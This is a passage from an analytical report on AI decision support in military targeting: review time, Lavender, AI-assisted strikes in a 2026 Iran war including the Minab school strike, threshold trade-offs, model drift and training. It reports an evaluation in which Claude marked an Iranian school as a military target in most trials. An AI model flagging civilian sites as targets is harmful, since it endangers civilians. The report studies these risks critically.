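Together the questions take four and a quarter minutes, which leaves 45 seconds of the five-minute window for the rest of the captain's work. If two more recommendations arrive in that window, reviewing all three properly takes nearly 13 minutes. Helpers can shorten this, since a drone operator can look for civilians while the artillery observer compares weapons. But somebody has to tell them what to check and combine their answers.

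The question about excessive harm takes only half a minute here, but it is probably the most demanding, because the captain has to keep the answers to the previous four questions in mind. That is about as much as working memory usually holds, and a radio call at that moment may force the captain to start again. Better software could greatly shorten the search for facts without making this judgment easier.

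### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about hurried review in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially a database of people. It combines data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the highest-scoring people for possible attack. A companion system called Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel.

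The 20-second figure comes from an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has defended Gospel by saying that a human must always approve a strike, and has played the system down by comparing it to a spreadsheet.

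Both accounts could be accurate, because the officer described what he did and the military described what its rules require. His figure is one anonymous person's estimate and cannot establish an average for the whole force. Four dozen reviews a day at 20 seconds each would take only 16 minutes, so if his account is right, he may have hurried partly because he thought checking was pointless, and not only because he was short of time. In the farmhouse example, 20 seconds would be enough to find out how old the information was, but not to look for a family.

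Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. The first takes over analytical work, while the second can also let people hand over the moral decision about who may be killed. Their load would then feel lighter, even though nobody had done the moral reasoning.

### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used AI-supported targeting on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His spokesman, Captain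 Timothy Hawkins, said AI did the initial screening so analysts could focus on verification, according to a fuller copy of the Bloomberg story in Jewish World Review.

These statements assign the decision to people but omit how long they spent on it. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figure may leave out people who reviewed the targets later.

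Accounts of the AI's role in choosing targets also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. President Trump blamed Iran, but the New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026).

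The site had once been part of a military compound. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the record. An optional process called target vetting checks the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for this strike.

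Officials have given different accounts of what AI contributed to the mistake. In March they told The New York Times that it was probably a common human error and unlikely to result from new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who took the same view. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials described the inquiry's findings to Bloomberg in September. They said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the short time for finalising targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

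*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report of a different failure. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". Staff need time and permission to act on such warnings, but they also need a reason to look at other evidence when they trust a system because it gives none. Both failures may have occurred, perhaps with different software.

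The accounts agree that the error stemmed from outdated information. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that they do not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the inquiry had been almost complete for months, though the Pentagon said it was continuing.

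Newer images alone might not have protected the school if software was examining them. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, asked several language models to mark military targets on satellite images from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the compound. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real. This simplified test does not show which software the military used in February or what that software produced.

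The Minab strike is better evidence about headquarters staff than about company commanders. People who launch a cruise missile usually cannot see its target, so they depend on earlier checks. A captain watching a drone feed might notice a playground, but would need time to look and the authority to stop the strike.

### When the human only confirms the selection

Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap*, an article in War on the Rocks, that fast operations can reduce command to approving whatever the software selects. He distinguishes this "triage trap" from automation bias, in which a captain sees both a farmhouse and a suspicious wood but chooses the farmhouse because the software ranks it first. In the triage trap, the wood never appears on the screen, so being more sceptical about the farmhouse will not help the captain find the wood.

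Talbert's evidence for this is mostly illustrative. In a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost a man who had lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera's feed a lower priority and promoted stronger matches elsewhere. An analyst found the man later by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. Talbert does not claim that this proves a general pattern, and does not measure how often commanders approve a target because they see no alternative.

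People without AI also filter information, make mistakes and leave old records in place. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser who called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Even the Patriot crews Talbert cites as a precedent, who helped shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, used simpler automation and had contrary evidence in front of them. A fair test would compare mistakes made with and without AI on the same targets in the same amount of time, but the reports from Gaza and Iran offer no such comparison.

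Not every bad strike should be blamed on AI, since some result from human error, but speed can multiply the consequences of those errors. If 1 percent of the records in a target database are wrong, a force that hits 50 targets a day makes ten mistakes in 20 days and may discover the problem after the first. At 1,000 targets a day, it makes all ten on the first day. Software could also catch some of these errors before a strike. Targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times report suggested automatically comparing military records with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

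Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or uncertainty. He also proposes having one person find the target and another authorise the strike, hiding the confidence score until the reviewer has made an initial judgment, and requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

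These safeguards add work, as Talbert acknowledges, and some may be impractical for a small unit or for missile defence, where decisions must be made in seconds. A company in contact may not have a second qualified person free. Giving a one-sentence reason probably adds the least work for a captain, who could say, "That mortar is hitting second platoon, and we see no civilians." A captain who cannot finish the sentence still has something to check. Under pressure, though, people could easily learn to recite a stock reason.

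### Measured evidence from medical triage

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. Knowing two people's injuries does not settle whom to choose, and targeting also involves choices that facts do not settle. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used combat triage as an example in its In the Moment programme, which seeks algorithms that can make such decisions without human oversight where trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. The programme also studies whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI system that chooses as they would.

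Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested part of this idea for the programme. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the company SoarTech, recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. Participants chose between casualties in written scenarios. They then saw a hypothetical decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario, and rated their trust in that decision-maker on a five-point scale. Some participants saw an explanation of the decision-maker's choice, some could open one with a button, and the rest had none.

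Participants trusted the decision-maker more when both had made the same choice, with the odds of a higher rating 1.87 times as great (p = 0.02). The correlation between agreement and trust was weak, though, at 0.15 in the larger sample and 0.22 in the smaller one. The odds of a higher rating were 0.64 times as great with no explanation as with one available behind a button, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

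Smith and colleagues' regression does not support their conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision-maker. The estimated loss of trust without an explanation was smaller when people agreed than when they disagreed, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The study measured trust, not cognitive load, speed or the quality of decisions. Even so, the effect of agreement on trust suggests a risk for a commander's display. A captain who already wants to shell a farmhouse may trust software more because it recommends the same thing, although its agreement is not evidence about whether a family is in the cellar. An AI system built to copy the captain's values could increase this risk because it would also copy what the captain tends to overlook. Such a system might save a medic seconds when there are 20 casualties, but delegating the choice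 to it is different from helping the medic choose well.

### Responsibility that stays with the leader

After a strike, a junior leader may have to explain why it seemed lawful at the time. Lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available then, and war-crimes law applies mainly to deliberate or reckless conduct, so an honest and reasonable mistake will not usually lead to a conviction. A captain under fire may still worry about an investigation, and will have to live with the results of the strike whatever the investigation finds.

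AI could make the legal question harder by putting more information within reach. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked investigators to establish whether those responsible for the Minab attack "should have known" that a school was there. If the software holds a newer photograph or a warning three clicks away, an investigator can ask why the captain did not open it. Others may therefore expect the captain to check more, even with no more time to do so.

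The leader cannot easily pass this responsibility back. Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data in Maven, and Cooper assigns every final decision to humans. Amnesty International treats reliance on outdated intelligence as a serious violation of the duty to verify targets. Hindustan Times reported that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. These findings concern a state and its armed forces, and they do not settle the guilt of any individual, from the analyst to the person who fired.

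Logging the software's advice can also influence a commander's decision. If the captain rejects the farmhouse strike and the mortar kills three soldiers, the log will show that the captain refused a strike the software scored at 0.87. If the captain approves the strike and the shell kills a family, the log will show that the captain followed the recommendation. A captain who expects superiors to be more lenient in the second case has a reason to approve.

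Feeling responsible can also improve checking, as the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues suggests, but the extra checks take attention from the rest of the fight. A unit can reduce this burden by recording with each target who verified it, when they did so and which questions are still open. The captain can then use the remaining minutes to work on those questions instead of guessing what headquarters has already checked.

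## Recalibrating a system during operations

Suppose snow falls overnight, and by morning the detection software is filling the captain's screen with boxes around boulders. The captain could raise the score an object needs before it appears, drop one of the drone feeds, set the software to look only for moving vehicles, ask for a retrained model, or switch the detector off. All five count as recalibration in Johnson's broad sense, but they require very different skills, and a captain could realistically do only some of them.

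| Change | Skill and access needed | Likely time | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the alert threshold | A view on how many false alarms one missed target is worth, and a control on the display | Seconds | The user, if the designers provided the control |
| Change the data feeds | Knowledge of what each sensor can see, and permission to connect it | Minutes for a connected feed, days or weeks for a new kind | A unit specialist, or the developer for a new kind |
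| Give the system another task | Knowledge of what the model already recognises | Minutes | The user or a unit specialist |
| Retrain the model | Machine-learning skill, labelled examples, computing power and a separate test | About a week to three months | The developer |
| Switch it off | An idea of what the unit will lose, and a switch | Seconds | The user |

The retraining times are based on American and Ukrainian programmes, and the other times are estimates for a system designed to allow such changes. Maven's users already have some of these controls. Probasco reports that they can choose which algorithms process their data, and that operators disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling.

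In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) imagines soldiers in an operations centre re-tasking a model. The model flags an odd pattern of armoured vehicles in a valley, and the soldiers wonder whether it is a feint or a screen for something valuable. They adjust the model's parameters to search for radio signals and supply trucks as well. These soldiers have time to form theories about the enemy. A captain under fire does not, and would do better to ask them for help than to try adjusting the model on a tablet.

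### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the easiest setting to change, but every change involves a trade-off. Suppose testers have measured the detector at three settings, and it is used on the road with 20 enemy vehicles among 1,000 objects. The rates below are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Each check again takes 40 seconds.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alerts | Time to check every alert |
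|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 45 minutes |
| High | 75% | 1% | 15 | 5 | 10 | 17 minutes |

Going from the medium setting to high removes 39 false alerts but misses three more vehicles, or one vehicle for every 13 false alerts avoided. Going from medium to low finds one more vehicle but adds 98 false alerts. The medium setting is therefore right for a captain who would accept more than 13 but fewer than 98 false alerts to find one more vehicle.

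On the enemy's main line of advance, where half of the 1,000 objects are enemy vehicles, the same change from medium to high would make the system miss 75 more vehicles while preventing only 20 false alerts. A setting that suits a quiet rear area could therefore be disastrous on the main line of advance.

Moving the threshold cannot make the detector better at telling vehicles from boulders. Suppose snow cuts the hit rate at the medium setting from 90 to 70 percent. The captain can lower the threshold until the hit rate returns to 90 percent, but the false-alarm rate might then reach 25 percent, producing 245 false alerts instead of 49. Reducing false alerts without missing more vehicles would require a better sensor or a retrained model.

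### Drift and its causes in war

Drift is a fall in a system's accuracy that happens when conditions no longer resemble its training data. An online shop's model may drift over months as customers' tastes change. In war, a snowfall can cause as much drift overnight, and the enemy has good reason to cause it deliberately.

A change in where and how armies fight can be enough to make recalibration necessary. In 2022, Ukrainian volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads to track Russian equipment. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the models lost much of their value once Russian forces had retreated from northern Ukraine and no longer moved freely along the roads. The team turned to drone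 footage, in which the same vehicles appear at changing angles, sizes and resolutions.

An enemy can deliberately create a need for recalibration by using camouflage. In June 2026, pictures emerged of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, he said. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

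UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that vision models often depend on very specific features, so hiding a few of them can defeat the model. Humphreys was reasoning from how such models work and gave no measured fall in detections. A former technology chief of US Central Command said that aircraft with tyres laid on their wings caused similar trouble. Zebra stripes on Russian trucks may still achieve little against a good system. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the result depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the drone also carries a thermal camera.

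Jamming produces similar symptoms by damaging or cutting off the data before they reach the model. Skydio, an American drone maker, sent Ukraine an older drone that used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming broke its links. Adjusting a threshold or retraining the model would not have helped. According to CSIS, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new drone.

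Planted data are harder to deal with because retraining the model, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. If soldiers label pictures of inflatable tanks as real ones, and developers retrain the model on those pictures, the new model will be more likely to mistake inflatable tanks for real ones.

In each case the captain sees only a run of bad alerts, but the right response depends on the cause. Snow may call for a different threshold, jamming for a different feed, and new paint for retraining. Suspected deception calls for keeping the doubtful images out of the training data until somebody has checked them.

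### Why one company would struggle to notice

Suppose the share of a system's alerts that are right falls from 90 percent to 75 percent. A single wrong alert isn't enough to show the drop, because one alert in ten was wrong before it. Somebody has to collect enough alerts with confirmed outcomes to distinguish the extra mistakes from chance.

The number of alerts needed depends on the risks the unit accepts. If it tolerates a 5 percent chance of judging a normally working system to be faulty, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 15 percentage points in the share of correct alerts, it needs about 33 alerts. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. The usual formula compares the size of the fall with how much the share of correct alerts would vary by chance in a sample of a given size.

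Among 33 alerts, a system working normally would produce three or four wrong ones on average, and the degraded system about eight. The unit could treat seven or more wrong alerts as a sign of trouble. This rule would raise a false alarm about 4 percent of the time and detect the degradation about 75 percent of the time, slightly below the target because the formula is an approximation. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 90 to 50 percent would take about eight alerts, but detecting a drop from 90 to 85 percent would take about 250.

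A check counts here only if it establishes what the object was, which may mean sending a drone closer or waiting for a platoon to get there. The 33 checks could therefore take much longer than the 22 minutes they would take at 40 seconds each. A company in contact might confirm ten alerts a day, so it would need more than three days to detect the decline, and the snow may have melted by then. At five a day, it would need about a week.

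The alerts that a company checks are also an unrepresentative sample. If a captain checks only the doubtful ones, the system will look less accurate than it is. If the company fires on the convincing ones immediately, nobody may be able to identify the targets from the wreckage.

A company can learn little about missed vehicles from even a perfect record of alerts. Suppose one object in three is an enemy vehicle, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, and the hit rate falls from 90 to 45 percent. The detector now misses 55 of every 100 enemy vehicles instead of 10, yet the share of alerts that are correct falls only from 90 to 82 percent. The company would need to check about 100 alerts to notice that drop. It would learn more by flying the drone over its own trucks, whose positions it knows, and counting how many the detector marks. This test takes minutes, though it is imperfect because the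 enemy's vehicles look different.

A captain can also make the opposite mistake and ask for a retrained model when the current one still works. With the same detector at its original settings, the share of correct alerts falls from 90 to 75 percent if enemy vehicles go from one object in three to one in seven. This can happen simply because the enemy has withdrawn.

A higher headquarters is much better placed to detect drift. If ten companies each check five alerts a day and record the result with one tap, their brigade will have 50 results by evening. The brigade must still compare them by place and weather, because good results from nine companies on clear ground can hide poor results from one in the snow.

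Software that recommends courses of action is even harder to monitor. Pfaff points out that soldiers can check a label such as "tank" against the sensor data, but cannot know in advance whether a plan will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the recommendation was good, since a plan that failed may have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious pattern. A company commander therefore cannot count right and wrong answers, and has little chance of noticing that the software has got worse.

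### Corrections made during exercises

The best-documented American case of drift involves the Maven Smart System. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could be better, so they worked with the developers and improved its performance across different weather conditions.

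The programme ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to match regular exercises. Probasco does not say how long the weather fix took, so it may have taken more or less than one cycle. Ninety days is fast for military procurement, but far too slow for a captain who needs the system to work in snow that fell overnight.

The soldiers in this account noticed the problem by using the system, without any formal test. They belonged to a headquarters built around targeting, which had developers to call on and probably saw far more alerts than a company-sized unit would. The programme also hired a firm, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously. At times it gave the same computer-vision task to several vendors, so a unit could in principle switch to a rival model that works better in snow while the developers improve the first one.

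In the second DASH experiment, a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, but Henley does not report that anyone made the change and measured the result. The tools had been in development for only two weeks, so a large early gain would not be surprising.

If one adjustment can raise a tool's accuracy by 20 percentage points, a mistaken one could presumably lower it by as much. It takes about 20 scored recommendations to distinguish a tool that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 70 percent of the time. Evaluators can score the recommendations in an experiment, but a battle manager who changes a setting in combat may never find out whether it helped.

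### How Ukraine updates its models

Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets, partly because these models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, covers about 20,000 square kilometres. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. The crews who rely on the warnings do not have to recalibrate anything, but during that week they cannot count on the network to recognise the new drone.

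The Avengers team keeps a large collection of labelled footage inside the defence ministry. A drone maker can ask for the part that matches its camera and usual flying height. Developers submit their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. They "cannot copy or extract the data itself", the ministry's inspector general told UNITED24 Media. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reported in March 2026 that a new platform offers allies and companies constantly updated data. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence firms will get access on the same terms.

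The team tests models on footage left out of training, including shots of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. These tests matter whenever developers retrain a model in a hurry, because a model that has just learned to recognise striped trucks may have become worse at recognising plain green ones. A company at the front has neither the test footage nor the time to use it.

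In these cases, specialists retrain the systems, while front-line units mostly supply data and receive updates. Junior commanders therefore do not have to do the most technical kind of recalibration. CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, so figures such as the one-week figure for Zvook come partly from the developers themselves. These figures also do not show how often an update arrived too late.

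An update can also create work for the people who receive it. A captain who has learned over a month that the detector mistakes haystacks for trucks may go on discounting its alerts near farms after an update has fixed the fault. A one-line notice of what has changed and what may now go wrong would help the captain adjust how much to trust the alerts.

### Tools that soldiers build themselves

Some American soldiers have started building their own AI tools. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* describes how Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the chief maintenance officer of an intelligence battalion, used Maven to combine data on the unit's people, equipment and property. He had first worked with such systems only the year before. "No one told me I couldn't," he said. The battalion has used the tools since October 2025, and they have begun to spread to its brigade.

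A non-commissioned officer built a tool called VECTOR on an official data platform to help soldiers prepare for promotion boards. Its announcement promised access to historical board data, but officials said VECTOR did not have this sensitive data. The Army had not approved the tool and suspended it within days for what a spokesperson told DefenseScoop was a "compliance review".

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, later praised both tools as examples of the initiative he wants. He says soldiers should be able to experiment on approved platforms, which he compares to a safe playground with a fence and cameras. Some have overstepped, for example by doing intelligence work on a platform that was not ready for it, but he says technical safeguards usually catch this and the problem is then handled through training.

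These cases show that people outside a laboratory can adapt an AI platform to their unit's needs. But a mistake in a targeting tool can kill people before anyone reviews it, a far more serious result than the embarrassment and afternoon of extra work caused by a mistake in a readiness report. Davis also built his tools in a battalion at its home base, where no enemy was trying to feed them false information.

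### Changes without authority

Johnson fears that leaders under pressure to decide faster "may make unauthorized modifications to algorithms". His examples are changing how people and machines share the work, ignoring the system's recommendations, and launching their own countermeasures when an enemy attacks the system. This could put them in conflict with other parts of the force or with the aims of political leaders. He cites no case in which it has happened. Ignoring a recommendation seems out of place on his list, since a decision support system leaves the decision to the commander, who needs no permission to disagree with it.

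The warning matters more when other units depend on the same settings. Suppose two neighbouring companies each face 20 vehicles among 1,000 objects, and one captain raises the threshold from medium to high without telling battalion. If unchecked alerts go straight to the battalion's map, it will show 25 marks in front of that captain's company and 67 in front of the other, although the enemy is equally strong in both places. The battalion commander may then send the reserve to the wrong company.

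Forbidding all changes is also risky, especially when jamming cuts the company off from specialists, a danger Johnson himself raises. If the link to battalion is down for two days and snow raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 15 percent, the road with 20 enemy vehicles will now produce about 165 alerts, 147 of them false. A captain who may not change the settings will probably stop looking at the screen, and the company will in effect have switched the system off without telling anyone, even though the official settings are unchanged.

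It would be more sensible to base permissions on how easily someone can undo a change and how far its effects spread. A captain can reverse a threshold change in seconds, and the battalion can allow for it if the map shows which setting each company is using. Retraining changes the model in ways the display doesn't show, and a faulty version may spread to every unit that receives the update. Even a captain cut off for a week has no good reason to retrain the model.

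### Embedded developers and preset limits

During the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, engineers from the companies worked beside soldiers and marines, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Palantir's engineers also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad. The engineers believed that working this closely with the troops helped them improve the software faster, and leaders in government and industry agreed. All of them had a stake in the programme's success, and Probasco had no similar unit without engineers for comparison. Still, this arrangement should work well for problems like the weather case, because the people who noticed the fault could speak directly to people who could fix it.

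Embedded developers are unlikely to reach most junior commanders in person. A brigade with three battalions of four companies would need 12 engineers to put one in each company, and would have to send civilians into close combat or train soldiers for new specialist posts. An engineer at brigade headquarters can serve all 12 companies, but only while the radios work. The supply of willing firms is also uncertain. Some of Maven's contractors accepted a loss or worked before they had a signed contract, and a small firm cannot do either for long.

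Limits set in advance can let a captain adjust the detector when the battalion and its specialists are out of reach. Before the operation, they would test the detector at a few settings and record the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each in snow and in clear weather. The captain could then choose among these settings, drop a feed that seems jammed, or switch the detector off without asking permission. The system would log each change, mark it on the battalion's map as soon as the link allowed, and return to the standard setting after a fixed time unless the captain renewed the change.

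White's proposal that commanders decide on confidence levels before combat follows the same reasoning. It moves the hardest part of the judgment, how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one vehicle, to a time when people can discuss it. The captain still has to notice that conditions have changed and pick a setting, but a card with instructions such as "snow: use setting two" makes this about as demanding as changing a radio channel. A staff officer who watches the forecast could take over this task for the whole battalion.

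The limits will sometimes be wrong because planners can test only the conditions they think of. For example, if striped trucks appear for the first time in a war and the detector misses them, a captain will have no setting to correct the problem. The captain can still stop treating a lack of detections as a sign that the road is clear, assign a soldier to watch the drone feed again, and send the images to people who can retrain the model.

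## Training: what has been proposed and what has been tested

A card that tells a captain which detector setting to use in snow helps only if the captain notices that the detector has gone wrong, remembers the card and can change the setting during a fight. Soldiers learn to do this through training, but Johnson thinks training is unlikely to be enough. Others propose training in several different skills, and most of the evidence for it comes from air defence, where crews have worked with automated systems for decades.

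### What the training is meant to teach

Most proposals start by teaching users how AI fails. A captain who knows that detectors do badly with anything unlike their training data will be suspicious of them when it first snows. In 2025 CSET recommended thorough training in what a decision support system can and cannot do, with an examination for anyone who uses one in lethal operations. Units would have to renew a certificate regularly. Each unit would also have a Responsible AI officer, similar to existing unit safety officers, who would teach the basics and record the system's faults and users' mistakes. CSET also recommended that commanders prepare their forces to change software settings as conditions change, which is close to Johnson's third task.

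*AI in Military Education* (Augier and Porchia) argues that teachers in US professional military education should bring AI into the classroom in ways that keep students thinking. *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (Delaporte, 2026), an article on French and NATO forces, calls for "AI literacy" at every level of command. The term usually means a working knowledge of what AI systems do, where they go wrong and how to question them.

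Catching a system's failure in 40 seconds takes more than knowing that it can fail. To teach this skill, Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, proposes simulated planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection. His proposal is for headquarters that plan whole campaigns, but a platoon leader could pause for a minute after each simulated contact and explain why the software's suggestion seemed right. Talbert wants armed forces to build his safeguards for strike decisions into training and evaluation as well as software. Where a small unit has no second person to authorise a strike, he suggests a short mental break or a second check.

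Leaders also need to be able to fight without the system. Delaporte compares AI to satellite navigation, which did not stop armies from teaching soldiers to use a map and compass. She wants exercises in which units lose their network or power, because an enemy will attack both early.

Tactical judgment is the hardest of these skills to teach. John Spencer, a retired Army officer interviewed by Military Times, says leaders develop it only under pressure. Bailey Weis, a former Marine, says people differ most after days of tiredness, heavy loads and lost sleep, which a morning in a simulator does not reproduce. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, is not sure that institutions can deliberately create the instincts his generation acquired in combat. None of the three offers data to support these views.

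By late 2026 armed forces had discussed more of these proposals than they had put into practice. Hochfellner wrote in September that training in campaign planning was not yet systematically designed to develop competence with AI. In June, Delaporte described armed forces as beginning to consider safeguards. The course that moved twelve soldiers' command post in Puerto Rico onto Maven had the more immediate aim of getting them to use the software.

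### The Vincennes and the Navy's research programme

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, but members of the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed. In response, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). For about nine years, its researchers studied how stress affects decisions in a ship's combat information centre and whether better displays and training could help.

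The researchers first observed experienced teams using the Navy's existing equipment in crowded, ambiguous scenarios. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the mistakes these teams made. They confused one track (the system's record of a moving aircraft or vessel) with another, such as 7003 with 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, as the Vincennes crew had, and attributed one track's behaviour to another. Some formed an early opinion of a track and kept it whatever they learned later. Many of these mistakes are failures of working memory and attention.

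The programme's studies also support Klein's account of how experienced leaders decide. When assessing a situation, officers matched events to a familiar pattern in 87 percent of cases and built a new explanation in 12 percent. They chose 94 percent of their actions by recognising which planned tactic applied.

The researchers therefore designed a display to help people recognise patterns while leaving them as many decisions as possible. One panel plotted each track's altitude and distance over time, so users didn't have to remember whether it was climbing. Another showed the planned responses and the best time for each. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, and any assumptions behind it, such as that the aircraft was armed.

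Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an early version of the display. Each worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with the display and two without it, in varying order. Five independent experts had decided which tracks were critical. Teams identified significantly more of these tracks with the display early in a scenario and midway through. The display made no difference near the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then.

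Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but no more likely to warn other aircraft or illuminate them with radar. The researchers note that holding back may have been the right choice if a commander understood the situation well.

Teams also passed less sensor data to one another by voice when they had the display. Morrison and colleagues report t = 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, which implies an average fall of about half the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. This is a moderate effect, but the test seems to treat 16 comparisons as independent when they came from only eight teams, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the t value suggests.

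Morrison and colleagues also conclude that the display contributed to lower workload. They describe results on its usefulness, ease of use and effects on awareness and communication, but no workload score. They expected less experienced officers to benefit more, but this experiment could not test that.

### The Navy's training experiments

The programme's other line of research was training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith say that earlier experiments, mostly with teams of three or five people, had shown that training improved performance under stress. Their summary gives no figures for the size of the gains.

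The programme's full training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, but the researchers cut it to five and a half for a final experiment in the late 1990s. Officers spent two and a half hours on a computer course in decision-making, half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork, and two and a half hours practising as a team in a simulator. The researchers prioritised decision-making and teamwork over stress management, even though stress was the reason for the programme.

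In the simulator, the team briefed itself and fought a scenario while observers noted examples of good and bad teamwork. An instructor then replayed the scenario on the new display and paused it at the difficult moments. In one, the rules of engagement required the crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Persian Gulf the aircraft could be close enough to fire at the ship before then. The team discussed what it would do next time, then fought a second scenario and led most of its own debriefing.

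A junior leader could prepare for AI recommendations in the same way. For example, a platoon leader might discuss what to do when a mortar is firing from a farmhouse that may shelter a family. The leader would still have to judge the real case, but would already know which facts to ask for. The method also makes the display a teaching tool, because people make their own decisions first and then see what it could have shown them.

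The final experiment would compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. The participants were experienced officers studying to become heads of department on ships. They would complete the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each scenario, and the researchers would track some participants' pupils. Only four teams had finished when Johnston and colleagues described the plan in 1999.

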